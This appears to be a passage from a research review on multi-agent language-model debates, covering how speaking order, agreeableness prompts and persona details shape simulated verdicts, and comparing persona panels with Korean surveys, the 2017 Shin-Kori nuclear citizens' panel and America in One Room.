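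Conformity also differs between models that are otherwise alike. A July 2026 revision of the study includes debates with DeepSeek-V3.2. Its inertia and verdicts resembled GPT's, but its conformity within a round was negative (−0.698), so each earlier speaker who chose a verdict roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek would choose it too.

Instructions can shift these tendencies, at least in the synchronous format. When the prompt gave agreement the same weight as correctness, all three models changed their verdicts more often, though GPT still changed its verdicts least often. When the prompt told each model to convince its opponent, deadlocks between Claude and GPT rose from 9.4 to 18.4 percent. Adding a sentence about the value of consensus to a prompt may therefore also change how easily agents give way to others.

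### One run for each order

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once to save money. This hardly matters for the overall percentages. With 1,000 dilemmas, chance moves a percentage by only a point or two, while reversing the order of Claude and GPT moved first-round agreement by about 50 points.

Smaller differences between experiments need more careful interpretation. In the first round of the synchronous debates, GPT cleared the poster on 78.8 percent of the dilemmas when its partner was Claude and on 84.9 percent when its partner was Gemini. GPT had not yet read anything from either partner, so some difference between the experiments other than the partner's arguments must have contributed to the six-point gap.

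One run per order is too few to show that speaking order changed the verdict on a single dilemma, because a different verdict in the reverse order may only reflect run-to-run variance. Each model also judged all 1,000 dilemmas alone three times, which gives a rough idea of how often a verdict changes by chance. GPT's solo verdicts matched its first-round verdicts in the synchronous debates on about 86 percent of the dilemmas, Claude's on 71 to 78 percent and Gemini's on about 54 percent.

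These figures reflect both rerun variance and sensitivity to the prompt, because the solo instructions did not mention a debate. The change of prompt clearly affected Gemini's verdicts. Claude and GPT gave each verdict about as often under both prompts, so most of their mismatches are probably rerun variance. If so, Claude's verdict changes on a rerun for roughly one dilemma in four.

All three models are also old by now. Sachdeva and van Nuenen warn that newer ones, which reason before they answer, may behave differently.

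### Partisan debates in six orders

An early advantage might not last through a longer discussion. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* with a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a neutral agent, normally all running on Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds of argument and closing statements. The partisans had instructions to win over the neutral agent, which had instructions to listen to both sides. Afterward, a separate model, Mistral 7B, scored each speech from 1 to 7 on how strongly it agreed with a statement about the topic.

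The researchers tried all six speaking orders. Order affected the average scores in the debates on abortion (p = 0.00017), climate change (p = 0.000035) and gun violence (p = 0.010). Differences at least this large would be unlikely if order had no effect, but the p-values don't show how large the effect was. The effect appeared mainly in the opening statements and the first rounds. All three agents leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did.

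By the closing statements, the scores tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. In all these experiments, Republican agents tended to move toward the Democratic position as the debate went on, and neutral agents stood closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. If the model has a default position to which its agents drift, debates that start in different places will end in the same place even if the agents never weigh both sides or correct for the first speech.

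Bandaru and colleagues also found that Republican agents moved much further from their opening attitudes in the last speech when they were told the debate was ending than when the same speech was treated as another round. Final scores may therefore partly reflect how agents respond to the announcement, regardless of speaking order.

The stopping rule may help explain why order affected the outcome of the Reddit debates so much more. Those debates ended as soon as the models agreed, so when GPT adopted Claude's verdict in the first round, that verdict was final. The partisans had to continue for ten rounds even if one softened its position, and their personas gave them a side to return to.

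For their other experiments, Bandaru and colleagues had the neutral agent speak first, then the Republican, then the Democrat, so that neither partisan could set the tone. This order still isn't symmetrical, because only the Democrat always speaks directly after the opposing partisan.

### One strong agent and two weak ones

Neither of these studies can show whether order makes a verdict worse, because their questions have no agreed answers. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) used 798 multiple-choice questions with known answers, mostly on graduate-level science and other academic subjects, plus algebra problems. Each debate had three agents, two copies of a weaker model and one of a stronger model. They spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers decided the result. The strong agent always spoke first in one condition and last in the other. The study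 ran both conditions with ten pairs of models, all at temperature 0.

They also measured influence on the debate's outcome. They first had each model answer every question alone, then selected the questions on which the strong and weak models had given different answers and the debate had ended in one of those two. The strong agent's influence is the percentage of these questions on which the debate ended in the answer it had given alone.

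| | Strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent's influence | 79.84% | 58.83% |
| Accuracy of the debate | 68.78% | 66.43% |

Alone, the strong models answered 62.32 percent of the questions correctly and the weak ones 41.29 percent, so debate helped in both orders. The weak agents had two of the three votes, so the strong agent could win a disagreement only if at least one of them switched to its answer. When it spoke first, it won about four out of five disagreements.

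The accuracy figures understate how often order changed the result. About 45 percent of the questions met the conditions for measuring influence, and a shift of 21 points on those amounts to about 9 percent of all questions, while accuracy changed by only 2.3 points. The two figures differ because the weak agents were sometimes right when the strong one was wrong, and sometimes both sides were wrong. On a policy question, all of these cases would be different verdicts.

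The size of the effect depended on how unequal the agents were. With an average gap in ability, the stronger agent gained 21 points of influence by speaking first. This advantage shrank by about 0.39 points for each additional percentage point of gap between the two models' solo accuracy, so a gap 20 points wider than average would reduce it to about 13. A much more capable agent can remain influential even when it speaks last. Personas in a simulated citizens' panel usually all run on the same model, which would make the gap zero. However, Xu and colleagues did not test a zero gap, and a model that debates copies of itself may also behave differently.

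Xu and colleagues describe the result as a first-speaker bias, but their design also changes how much opposition the strong agent faces when it speaks. If it speaks last, two agents have already spoken and probably agree with each other, whereas if it speaks first, it faces no opposition yet. Its loss of influence when it speaks last could come from the late turn, from the pressure of two opponents, or from both. Testing a third order, with the strong agent between the two weak ones, would help separate these explanations. For an experimenter who only has to pick an order, however, the combined effect is the relevant one.

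The models ran on a hosted service, where temperature 0 does not guarantee identical reruns. This noise is unlikely to explain the difference, since it should not consistently favor one speaking order across thousands of debates.

Speaking first can also be a disadvantage. *CalBench* (2026) tests agents that arrange meetings while trying to keep their calendars private. The first speaker must propose times before knowing how much the others will reveal. First speakers gave away more private information than later ones (4.71 against 3.78 on the benchmark's scale of excess privacy loss), but speaking order had much less effect on the quality of the schedule. Order might likewise change what agents disclose in a deliberation without changing what they decide.

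### Less agreeable agents

Xu and colleagues then asked whether a personality prompt could restore the influence that the strong agent lost by speaking last. They used two traits from the Big Five, a standard psychological description of personality. Agreeableness is a tendency to cooperate and accommodate others, and extraversion is a tendency to be sociable and assertive. A prompt set one trait to high or low and the other four to neutral, and added instructions on how to behave. It went either to the strong agent or to both weak ones. The strong agent spoke last in every condition, and the table shows changes from the same order without a personality prompt, in percentage points:

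| Prompt | Strong agent's influence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent less agreeable | +9.55 | +1.64 |
| Strong agent more agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak agents less agreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Weak agents more agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Strong agent less extraverted | −4.14 | −2.53 |
| Strong agent more extraverted | −3.04 | −2.21 |
| Weak agents less extraverted | +3.94 | +0.78 |
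| Weak agents more extraverted | +3.92 | +0.09 |

Influence always moved toward the less agreeable side. Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered a little under half of the 21 points of influence it had lost by speaking last, and about 70 percent of the lost accuracy. Making it more agreeable reduced accuracy more than moving it from first to last place did.

Giving the strong agent more influence did not always improve the answers. When only the strong agent had a prompt, its influence was 68.38 percent and accuracy was 68.08 percent. When the researchers made the strong agent less agreeable and the weak agents more agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose to 71.43 percent, but accuracy fell to 67.23 percent. Weak agents that give way too easily probably also withhold correct objections.

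Extraversion mainly changed how much the agents wrote. High-extraversion prompts generally produced longer justifications, but these did not win more disagreements. The side that received an extraversion prompt lost three to four points of influence whether the prompt set the trait high or low. Some of this loss might come from the additional instructions rather than the trait, because the comparison condition had no personality prompt instead of one with every trait set to neutral. The same doubt applies to the exact size of the agreeableness effects, but not to their direction, because high and low agreeableness moved influence in opposite ways.

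These results are relevant to any simulated deliberation whose personas include a temperament. A life story that describes one citizen as easygoing and another as stubborn may decide who prevails, and speaking late could further disadvantage the easygoing one. Demographic details such as age or occupation may have a different effect. Xu and colleagues knew which agent was more often right and could make that one resistant, but an experimenter who made one side resistant in a debate about values would be choosing the winner.

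### When later opinions have more influence

*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that later positions carry more weight. In its debates, the agents first answer a question independently. Each agent then receives a list of the others' answers, and all the agents answer again simultaneously. The researchers changed only the order of the list.

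Placing the correct answers at the end often raised accuracy considerably. With ten agents and one round of debate, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, rose from 41.2 to 64.0 percent on logic puzzles. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 65.2 to 89.6 percent on questions about geometric shapes. Stronger models gained less. GPT-4o-mini rose from 87.2 to 90.4 percent on the logic puzzles, and Qwen-plus stayed at 94.0 percent.

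In another test, they collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to the same question. They listed the correct answers first, then added incorrect ones one at a time to the end. About 20 incorrect answers were enough to change the result by 50 percent, even though all 40 correct answers were still in the list. The same thing happened when the incorrect answers came first, so the later answers gained influence from their position, not their quality. However, this test used only a few selected questions.

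The two findings are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Zhang and colleagues rearranged finished answers, so the order could not affect their wording. Xu and colleagues changed the speaking order, which affected what the agents went on to write. Xu and colleagues draw this distinction themselves.

Suppose one agent favors answer A and two others favor B. In the list experiment, a reader sees A, B, B or B, B, A, and the answers near the end have more influence. In a conversation that opens with A, the second speaker may read the argument and switch, so the third speaker sees A, A. Any extra weight on the latest speech then favors A. Speaking early can therefore be an advantage in a conversation even if every agent pays more attention to the latest speech it has read.

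This explanation fits the results, but nobody has yet tested both effects with the same models and questions. An experimenter could run a round-robin debate, save the speeches, and show them to fresh agents in several orders before a vote. Differences between those votes would come from the order of the text, and any further difference between debates with different speaking orders would come from the conversation. Both effects could operate in Jang and colleagues' six-person Korean room, where agents vote privately after reading the whole transcript, because the first speaker can influence all the later speeches and the last speech is closest to the end of the prompt.

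### Random orders, simultaneous answers and averages

Drawing the speaking order at random, as in the Korean room, is the easiest remedy. Over many runs, no persona has a systematic advantage, but the effect of the order becomes part of the rerun variance. If an experimenter tossed a coin to decide whether Claude or GPT opened each Reddit debate, about 65 percent of debates would reach agreement in the first round on average, but the rate would be about 90 percent with one order and about 40 percent with the other.

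Randomizing the speaking order may also affect how much agents agree. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between fixed and random orders, but answers within a debate varied more when the order was random, which could change a recorded vote share.

When agents answer synchronously, none can follow an earlier speaker in the same round, but order can still affect the result. The debates in which Zhang and colleagues found such large effects were synchronous, and the effects came entirely from the order in which each agent saw the others' answers. Two agents avoid this problem because each has only one other answer to read. With three or more, the software has to put the answers in some sequence, and an experimenter who does not think about it may use the same sequence in every run.

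The synchronous format also changes the discussion. Claude, GPT and Gemini deadlocked in up to 17 percent of their synchronous debates but in almost none of their three-way round-robin debates. The synchronous result is not necessarily a truer measure of opinion than the round-robin result, because agents that don't respond to a point until everyone has spoken may miss a useful correction. People in a real meeting usually speak one at a time, and their order can matter too, so an experimenter who wants to predict such a meeting may have good reason to keep the turns.

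Zhang and colleagues propose a more active remedy for questions with a correct answer. Their method measures how much each agent's answer agrees with the others and puts the most widely shared answer last, where it has the most influence. This often helps when agreement is a sign of correctness. On the geometric questions, it raised one model's accuracy from 65.2 to 74.8 percent. On a question of values, the same method would further favor whatever most agents thought at the start, which is hard to justify if the aim is to get minority arguments heard.

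Averaging over speaking orders is the most informative remedy, but it takes the most computation. Two agents can speak in two orders and three agents in six, as in the experiments on Reddit disputes and partisan debates, but six agents can speak in 720. If the order can change in each of three rounds, six agents have about 373 million combinations, far too many to run.

A well-chosen sample of speaking orders can still balance the most important features. For six agents, a standard experimental plan called a Williams design needs only six orders. Across them, each agent speaks once in every position and comes directly after every other agent once. The second property matters because GPT's behavior depended on whether it spoke right after Claude. At 42 model calls per run, as in the Korean room, one run of each order would take 252 calls.

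Averaging across speaking orders can hide the effect of order, though. If three of the six orders produce a majority for penalties and the other three a majority for voluntary efforts, the average makes the public look evenly divided, when the verdict may depend entirely on who spoke first. Reporting the result for each order separately, with several runs of each, shows this dependence.

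## Simulated Korean citizens compared with a real deliberative poll

Averaging over speaking orders stops the verdict from depending on who spoke first, but only a comparison with real people can show whether it matches public opinion. Jang and colleagues made several such comparisons in their Korean experiment. They checked their personas' opinions against national surveys, tested how much the agents influenced one another, and restaged a poll on nuclear power that the South Korean government held in 2017.

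### Opinions before any discussion

The personas came from Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a collection of about a million invented people that the chip maker NVIDIA released in April 2026. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (Kim and Cho, 2026) explains that a statistical model first draws each person's sex, age, education, occupation and region to match official totals, and a language model then writes a life story to fit. Individual personas can still be unrealistic even when the totals are correct. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026) notes that the dataset's makers treated some attributes as unrelated, and checks the resulting combinations against official records, such as those on military service.

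Jang and colleagues selected 640 of these personas, four for each combination of sex, age band, education level and region. Each persona privately chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from two national surveys, one on the environment and one on the low birth rate. The table shows how many chose the first position when GPT-6-sol, the main model, played the personas at temperature 0.

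| First position, and the alternative | Personas | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 90% | 68% |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |
| Climate adaptation before switching energy sources | 97% | 70% |
| Renewable-energy technology before recycling technology | 12% | 51% |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
| More childcare support before a better curriculum | 79% | 58% |
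| Tax benefits before cash support | 11% | 56% |
| Easier housing loans before reserved homes for families | 98% | 53% |

The average gap is 31 percentage points. People were fairly evenly divided on most of these questions, while the personas were close to unanimous on several.

The personas also failed to show which groups support a policy more. The researchers made 110 comparisons between pairs of groups, such as men and women, across the questions. The personas had the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with ten ties. For example, real people aged 60 and over supported stronger penalties more than those under 30 did (53 against 49 percent), but the older personas supported them less (32 against 39 percent).

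Personas within the same demographic group were also too similar to each other. The researchers gave them three of the environmental questions in their original form, in which respondents pick a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two personas of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same pair of options 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people from the same group. A deliberation among such personas therefore starts with much less variety than one among real citizens, unless the experimenter deliberately groups personas who disagree.

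Kim and Cho tested the same collection on a different subject, the use of digital services such as video streaming and generative AI. They had two other models play about 8,000 personas each, and the average error was 14 to 19 points. Correcting the answers with 30 percent of the real survey data reduced the error within groups of the same sex and age to between 4 and 5 points, but using those real answers directly, without any personas, gave an error of 3.6 points. The corrected personas were more accurate than the real answers alone only when few real answers were available.

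### Life stories and question formats

Jang and colleagues found that adding detail to the personas beyond basic demographics did not reduce the average error. Without any persona, GPT-6-sol's answers were 41 points from the surveys. Telling it only that it was a Korean citizen reduced the gap to 39 points, and adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30. With the full profile and life story, the gap was 31.

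That average error hides large changes on single questions. On climate technology, adding life stories to the personas' demographic details reversed the majority, reducing the share who preferred renewables to recycling from 76 percent to 12 percent. The real figure was 51 percent.

The form of the question had similar effects. Replacing the choice between two positions with the original questionnaire changed the average gap over seven comparable questions from 29 to 31 points. But it raised support for stronger penalties from 43 to 71 percent and the preference for renewables from 12 to 94 percent.

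On housing, a forced choice between two policies also hid what the personas favored. Almost all of them chose easier loans over reserved homes, but when given the full list of options, only 2.7 percent put either policy in their top two. Nearly all included building dedicated housing, which about a third of real respondents chose. A debate limited to loans and reserved homes would have left out the personas' preferred policy.

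### Different starting majorities, similar endings

The researchers filled 20 evenly split discussion rooms for each question except the one on flexible work, which they could not split evenly because almost no persona took the second position. On six of the other seven questions, the even split turned into a clear majority within three rounds.

The next table shows how many of the six agents, on average, chose the first position at the end. The last column converts the survey of real people to the same scale. In the monologues, the same agents spoke without seeing one another's contributions.

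| Question | Debate | Monologue | People surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or growth | 5.70 | 5.70 | 4.1 |
| Penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 | 3.2 |
| Climate adaptation or energy | 5.95 | 6.00 | 4.2 |
| Renewables or recycling | 1.50 | 1.45 | 3.0 |
| Childcare or curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 | 3.5 |
| Tax benefits or cash | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| Loans or reserved homes | 5.70 | 5.55 | 3.2 |

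Jang and colleagues also ran rooms in which all six agents started on the same side. On six of the seven questions, these rooms ended close to where the balanced rooms did, whichever side they had started on. Some rooms ended with a majority for a position that no agent had held at the start. In one set of rooms run with another model, GPT-6-luna, all six agents started in favor of a better curriculum and ended in favor of childcare support.

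When choosing between tax benefits and cash, 119 of the 120 agents in the balanced rooms ended in favor of cash, but 56 percent of the people surveyed preferred tax benefits. Repeating the deliberation with new seeds would almost certainly give the same verdict, and changing the starting majority would make little difference. Rerunning the simulation would therefore give false reassurance about its accuracy.

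The survey measures opinion before discussion, so it can't rule out that real citizens would have moved to cash after three rounds of argument. But nothing in the survey suggests near-unanimity, while the personas chose cash by 89 to 11 percent before any discussion.

The 20 rooms per question are also less independent than they look. Only about a dozen of the 640 personas preferred reserved homes to easier loans, and they had to fill 60 seats, so the same personas appeared repeatedly.

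### Drift toward the model's own view

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had already seen agents converge in this way in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They staged debates between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a "default" agent told only that it was an American. They repeated each debate 40 times with different personas and averaged the attitudes. The default agent's attitude hardly changed, and the partisans' attitudes moved toward it. The partisans' attitudes shifted the same way when the researchers left the default agent out.

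Two Republican agents who talked to each other also became more moderate, but in a study of English voters that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite, groups of like-minded people became more polarized.

To test whether the model itself caused the drift, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 answers from an agent with a partisan persona, then repeated the debates with the original personas. After training on Republican answers, all three agents took more Republican positions, including the Democrat. This is stronger evidence than the drift alone, because only the model had changed.

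Those models are several generations old, but later work has found similar behavior. *DEBATE* (2025) compares agents with 2,788 people who held discussions in groups of four. The agents came to agree with one another more than the people did, although training them on human discussions brought their stated positions closer to the human pattern.

Jang and colleagues followed the 2024 protocol, and their results suggest that "the model's own view" needs a more careful definition. GPT-6-sol chose climate adaptation over switching energy sources in 1 percent of its answers without a persona, 19 percent as an unspecified Korean citizen, and 97 percent with the full personas. The rooms ended almost unanimously for adaptation. They moved toward the answer that the model usually gives when it plays these personas, which is the opposite of the answer it usually gives without a persona.

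Questioning a model beforehand, even with personas, doesn't reliably predict where a simulated group will end up. When GPT-4.1-mini played the personas, fewer than a quarter preferred easier housing loans, and without a persona it never chose them. Yet its groups ended with about four of six agents in favor of loans, whichever side had the majority at the start.

### How much the other agents matter

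Agents may change their minds during a debate for reasons other than what the other agents say. As a control, Jang and colleagues ran the same rooms as sealed monologues, in which each agent speaks as often as in a debate but sees only its own earlier turns.

The monologues produced nearly the same final counts as the debates, as the table above shows for the main model. Across the six models, 41 to 50 percent of agents changed sides in debates and 39 to 44 percent in monologues. For five of the six models, the 90 percent confidence interval for the average difference in the final count between the two formats stayed within half an agent per room. For Qwen-3.8-flash, it ran from 0.16 to 0.68 agents.

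A second control, called a re-ask, left out the speeches as well, so the agents just answered the same private question again at temperature 0. With GPT-6-sol, 16 percent of the answers changed, and the range across models was 5 to 30 percent. The changes went in both directions, so the rooms stayed close to an even split. Rerun variance can therefore account for part of the switching, but not for rooms ending on one side, which the agents' own speeches are enough to produce.

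Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used a similar control on questions with known answers. In their main test, 37 percent of the answers changed when agents reconsidered them without any information from others.

Equal averages don't prove that peers had no influence, because one room could move up and another down. The researchers therefore compared the rooms one by one. They also ran each monologue twice, since two runs of the same monologue can end differently by chance. For each room, they calculated

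excess = |debate − first monologue| − |first monologue − second monologue|

where each term is the final number of agents on the first position. Suppose a room ends with five such agents after the debate, two after the first monologue and three after the second. The debate differs from the first monologue by three agents, but the two monologues already differ by one, so the excess is two.

The excess averaged 0.32 agents per room for GPT-6-sol, and the averages for all the models ranged from 0.18 to 0.59. More than half of GPT-6-sol's excess came from the question about penalties or voluntary efforts, where it was 1.20 agents. This was the only one of the eight questions on which the personas were divided, with neither side above 65 percent. Peers apparently make a difference where the model has no strong tendency of its own, and much less of a difference elsewhere.

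The calculation uses two monologue runs but only one debate run, so the cause of the excess is partly unclear. Good arguments from peers could shift a room in a consistent direction. But a debate also exposes each agent to five other randomly generated speeches per round, which could make the outcome less predictable. A second run of each debate would help to distinguish these explanations, because a consistent shift should appear in both runs.

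*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), which also compares debate with agents that reflect alone for the same number of turns, finds a larger role for peers. It estimates that three debating agents amount to roughly one independent opinion, whereas agents that reflect alone stay considerably more independent. Both results can be true, because peers can make the agents within a room agree with one another without changing the average over many rooms. And where every agent drifts to the same answer on its own, as on cash support, there is little independence left for debate to remove.

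### One line that stops agents from changing sides

The next experiment added just one line to the prompt for each agent's first speech, stating which side the agent supported. The line did not appear in later rounds. Normally, the prompts do not remind agents of their initial answers at all.

With GPT-6-sol, this reduced the share of agents that changed sides from 48 percent to zero. With the other five models, the share fell from 40–49 percent to 1–15 percent. Having the agent argue for its side in an opening speech worked about as well. Whether the side was the agent's own survey answer or one the researchers assigned also made little difference, although agents held assigned positions less firmly in some models.

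The reminder seems to work through the agent's own speeches. After reading it, the agent argues for its side, and that speech is part of the text it reads before each vote. In a smaller test, Jang and colleagues hid the agents' own speeches from them when they voted, and 47 percent changed sides. When the hidden speeches were instead those of another agent on the same side, the share that changed sides stayed at zero. In the larger comparison, hiding an agent's own speeches brought the share back up to only 14 to 26 percent with GPT-6-sol, but to 55 to 65 percent with GPT-6-luna.

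This helps explain why final answers rarely changed in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, where committee members could see everyone's initial answers throughout. Once a member had stated an answer, its probability of choosing that answer again was close to 100 percent and hardly changed when a colleague disagreed.

An experimenter can therefore produce almost any amount of opinion change by choosing what the agents reread. A group that starts with three agents on each side usually ends with a large majority if the agents don't get the reminder, and usually keeps its even split if they do. Reruns with the reminder would give almost identical votes, but only because the experimenter fixed the result by choosing how many agents started on each side.

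This difference is not apparent in the transcripts. Two other models rated the speeches for quality of reasoning, concern for the common good, respect and engagement with earlier points. Rooms in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as ordinary ones on everything except concern for the common good. Agents in those rooms were also more likely to give reasons for both sides (86 percent compared with 61 percent). The ratings are rough, since the two models often disagreed about how well a speech justified its position, and so did two of the researchers who rated a sample by hand.

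Jang and colleagues suggest using such simulations to collect arguments for people to consider. In their debates, the average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first speech and 4.1 by the end. The surveys recorded only opinions, so it is still unknown whether different groups of Koreans would give these reasons.

### The 2017 panel on two nuclear reactors

In 2017, President Moon Jae-in suspended the construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a citizens' panel whether to resume it. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, the organizers surveyed 20,000 people and invited 500, of whom 471 took part to the end. The members received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 video lectures, then met for three days in October. They heard both sides, talked in moderated groups of nine or ten, and questioned the advocates.

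The panel recommended resuming construction by 59.5 to 40.5 percent (Jung, 2017, *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*). Jang and colleagues use a slightly different measure that excludes members who reserved judgment. By that measure, support for resuming was 57.0 percent before the panel received any information, 59.3 after the presentations and study materials, and 59.2 after the three-day meeting.

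Most of the undecided members had picked a side by the end of the meeting, which the last two figures don't show. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that about 130 members were undecided before the meeting and only about 13 afterward. Combined with the percentages, this means that the resume side gained roughly 70 members and the halt side roughly 50. The share stayed flat because the newly decided members split in about the same proportion as those who had already decided.

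Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, found that most of the panel wanted the country to use less nuclear power, so voting to resume construction did not always mean supporting nuclear power. Many members seem to have voted to finish the reactors because they saw no quick replacement.

### Six models that ended on the wrong side

Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of people who answered the first survey in 2017. They chose records whose mix of initial opinions, sexes and ages matched the panel's. They gave each agent its person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not the person's opinion on the reactors. The agents answered once, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated for three rounds in 83 rooms of six.

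The table shows the percentage in favor of resuming among those who chose a side. For the last column, each agent's first speaking prompt also included the answer that the real person the agent represented gave in the first survey, unless that person was undecided.

| | Before information | After information | After debate | After monologue | After debate, real answer restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
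| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction. GPT-4.1-mini came closest to the panel, but its 49.1 percent, practically a tie, was still ten points lower. A government that took the models' agreement as confirmation would have expected the wrong recommendation.

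GPT-6-luna and Qwen-3.8-flash would have passed a check made after the summaries, when both were within about four points of the panel. Three rounds of debate then moved each of them about 18 points away. Both had come that close by falling from much higher support, while the panel's support had risen slightly.

Run-to-run variance is too small to explain the errors. The researchers repeated the two pre-discussion surveys for each of the three conditions in the table, and no model's overall percentage varied by more than about five points, even though many individual answers changed. Most of those changes cancel out among 498 agents, but an error that nearly all agents share remains in the overall percentage.

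The real records did help the agents reproduce the direction of differences between groups. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the agents matched the direction in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, depending on the model. The invented personas had done no better than chance on their questions. Party affiliation may explain the improvement, since the invented personas had none, but the subject was also different. The agents' level of support within each group was still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

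Telling the agents their person's real answer brought every model closer to the panel, and five of the six then had a majority for resuming. But this was mostly because the agents took the side they were told, so the simulation added little to the answers the experimenter already had. Depending on the model, 30 to 49 percent of the agents given an answer had chosen differently after reading the summaries, and 88 to 100 percent of those ended on the side named in the prompt.

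The agents also differed from the panel in how many were undecided. In the panel, 35.8 percent chose to reserve judgment at the start and 3.3 percent at the end. The share of GPT-6-sol's agents who did so fell from 11 percent to zero, while 27 percent of Claude-Haiku-5.5's agents were still undecided after the debate.

### The same argument with four labels

Because debates and monologues ended with such similar results, the researchers directly tested how agents respond to someone else's argument. Each agent read one statement against the side it had taken after the summaries, then voted. The statement was the same each time, but the prompt attributed it to another participant, an expert, the agent itself or no one.

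| Label on the statement | GPT-6-sol agents that switched | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own last turn | 92.6% | 81–93% |
| No label | 74.5% | 36–91% |
| An expert | 33.5% | 15–76% |
| Another participant | 18.1% | 10–57% |

In every model, the statement moved fewer agents when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. Attributing it to an expert moved more agents than attributing it to a participant in five of the six models, but still fewer than leaving it unlabeled.

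The figure for an agent's own turn probably reflects consistency more than persuasion. The prompt did not contain the agent's earlier vote, so an agent that had supposedly just argued for halting had no record of holding a different view. Consistent with this, agents also followed whatever their own speeches said in the experiment with the one-line reminder. This may also explain why a monologue can have nearly as much effect as a debate, since the agent's own text has the most influence in both.

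Jang and colleagues did not give the labeled statements to people. Real citizens may also trust a stranger in their group less than an expert, so the low figure for participants does not by itself show that the agents behave unrealistically.

### A power plant with an invented name

The Shin-Kori poll is well known, and all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. This knowledge should have moved the simulation closer to the right result. To test whether it had some other effect, the researchers renamed the reactors "Garam units 1 and 2", removed the date and disguised the nearby places.

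No model came more than two points closer to the panel's final figure, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's support for resuming after the debate fell from 45.0 to 18.7 percent, and Claude-Haiku-5.5's fell from 36.9 to 20.3 percent. Familiarity with the poll therefore does not explain the models' errors, and it may have made some of them seem more accurate than they would on a new question.

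The new name also had a large effect before any discussion. In GPT-6-luna's first answers, support for resuming fell from 69.5 to 43.2 percent, far more than it varied between reruns. Some change is reasonable, because citizens may well have opinions about a real plant that they would not have about an invented one. But a researcher who invents a name to keep a model from recalling a famous case should expect the name to affect the result.

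### Three short rounds and three long days

The simulation left out most of what the panel experienced. The agents read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each instead of a 70-page book, and had no lectures, moderators or anyone to question. Jang and colleagues therefore treat their result as a test of whether agents can reproduce the effect of the whole session, not of how they would respond to the same session.

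The effect of the summaries calls for particular caution because the researchers wrote them and tested only one version. Support for resuming fell by up to 28 points right after the agents read them. With a different choice of facts about earthquakes, electricity prices or nuclear waste, support might have fallen less or even risen. But five of the six models already differed significantly from the panel before the agents read the summaries, so the summaries can't explain those earlier errors.

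Age, sex, province, occupation and party are also too little information to predict an individual's opinion. The average over hundreds of people is easier to predict because errors about individuals can cancel out, but the agents were still wrong on average. More detailed records might help, although the life stories in the first experiment did not, perhaps because a language model had made them up.

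The comparison with the panel is also incomplete. The committee released individual answers only for the first survey, so the researchers could compare percentages at each stage but not how individual members' answers changed. The panel had no equivalent of the sealed monologue either, because the organizers did not have a second group of citizens study the same materials and think alone for three days. It is therefore unknown how many of the roughly 120 people who made up their minds during the meeting did so because of the discussion.

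## Simulated American voters and the choice of model

All six models in the Korean poll ended on the same wrong side, but models can also differ in which way information moves opinion. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) had five models play the voters from a real American event and read balanced briefings. Depending on the model, the simulated voters became much less hostile to their political opponents, became more hostile, or hardly changed.

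The event was America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. It was a deliberative poll, in which organizers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. Researchers can use the change in opinion between the two surveys as a benchmark. *DeliberationBench* (2026), for example, uses deliberative polls to judge how language models influence their users' views.

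### Five models and the same briefings

Wali and Tayyab gave each persona 13 attributes of a real participant, including party, age, race, income and state. The first prompt contained a question, the persona's description and a request to answer with only a number. The second prompt added a briefing at the top, with arguments for and against various policies, but did not include the model's first answer. All five models ran at temperature 0.

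The shift is the second answer minus the first. The researchers compare it with the shift among the real participants and sort the result into four classes. In a match, the personas move in the same direction as people and by a similar amount. In an overshoot, they move in the same direction but much further. In a reversal, they move the opposite way, and in rigidity they hardly move.

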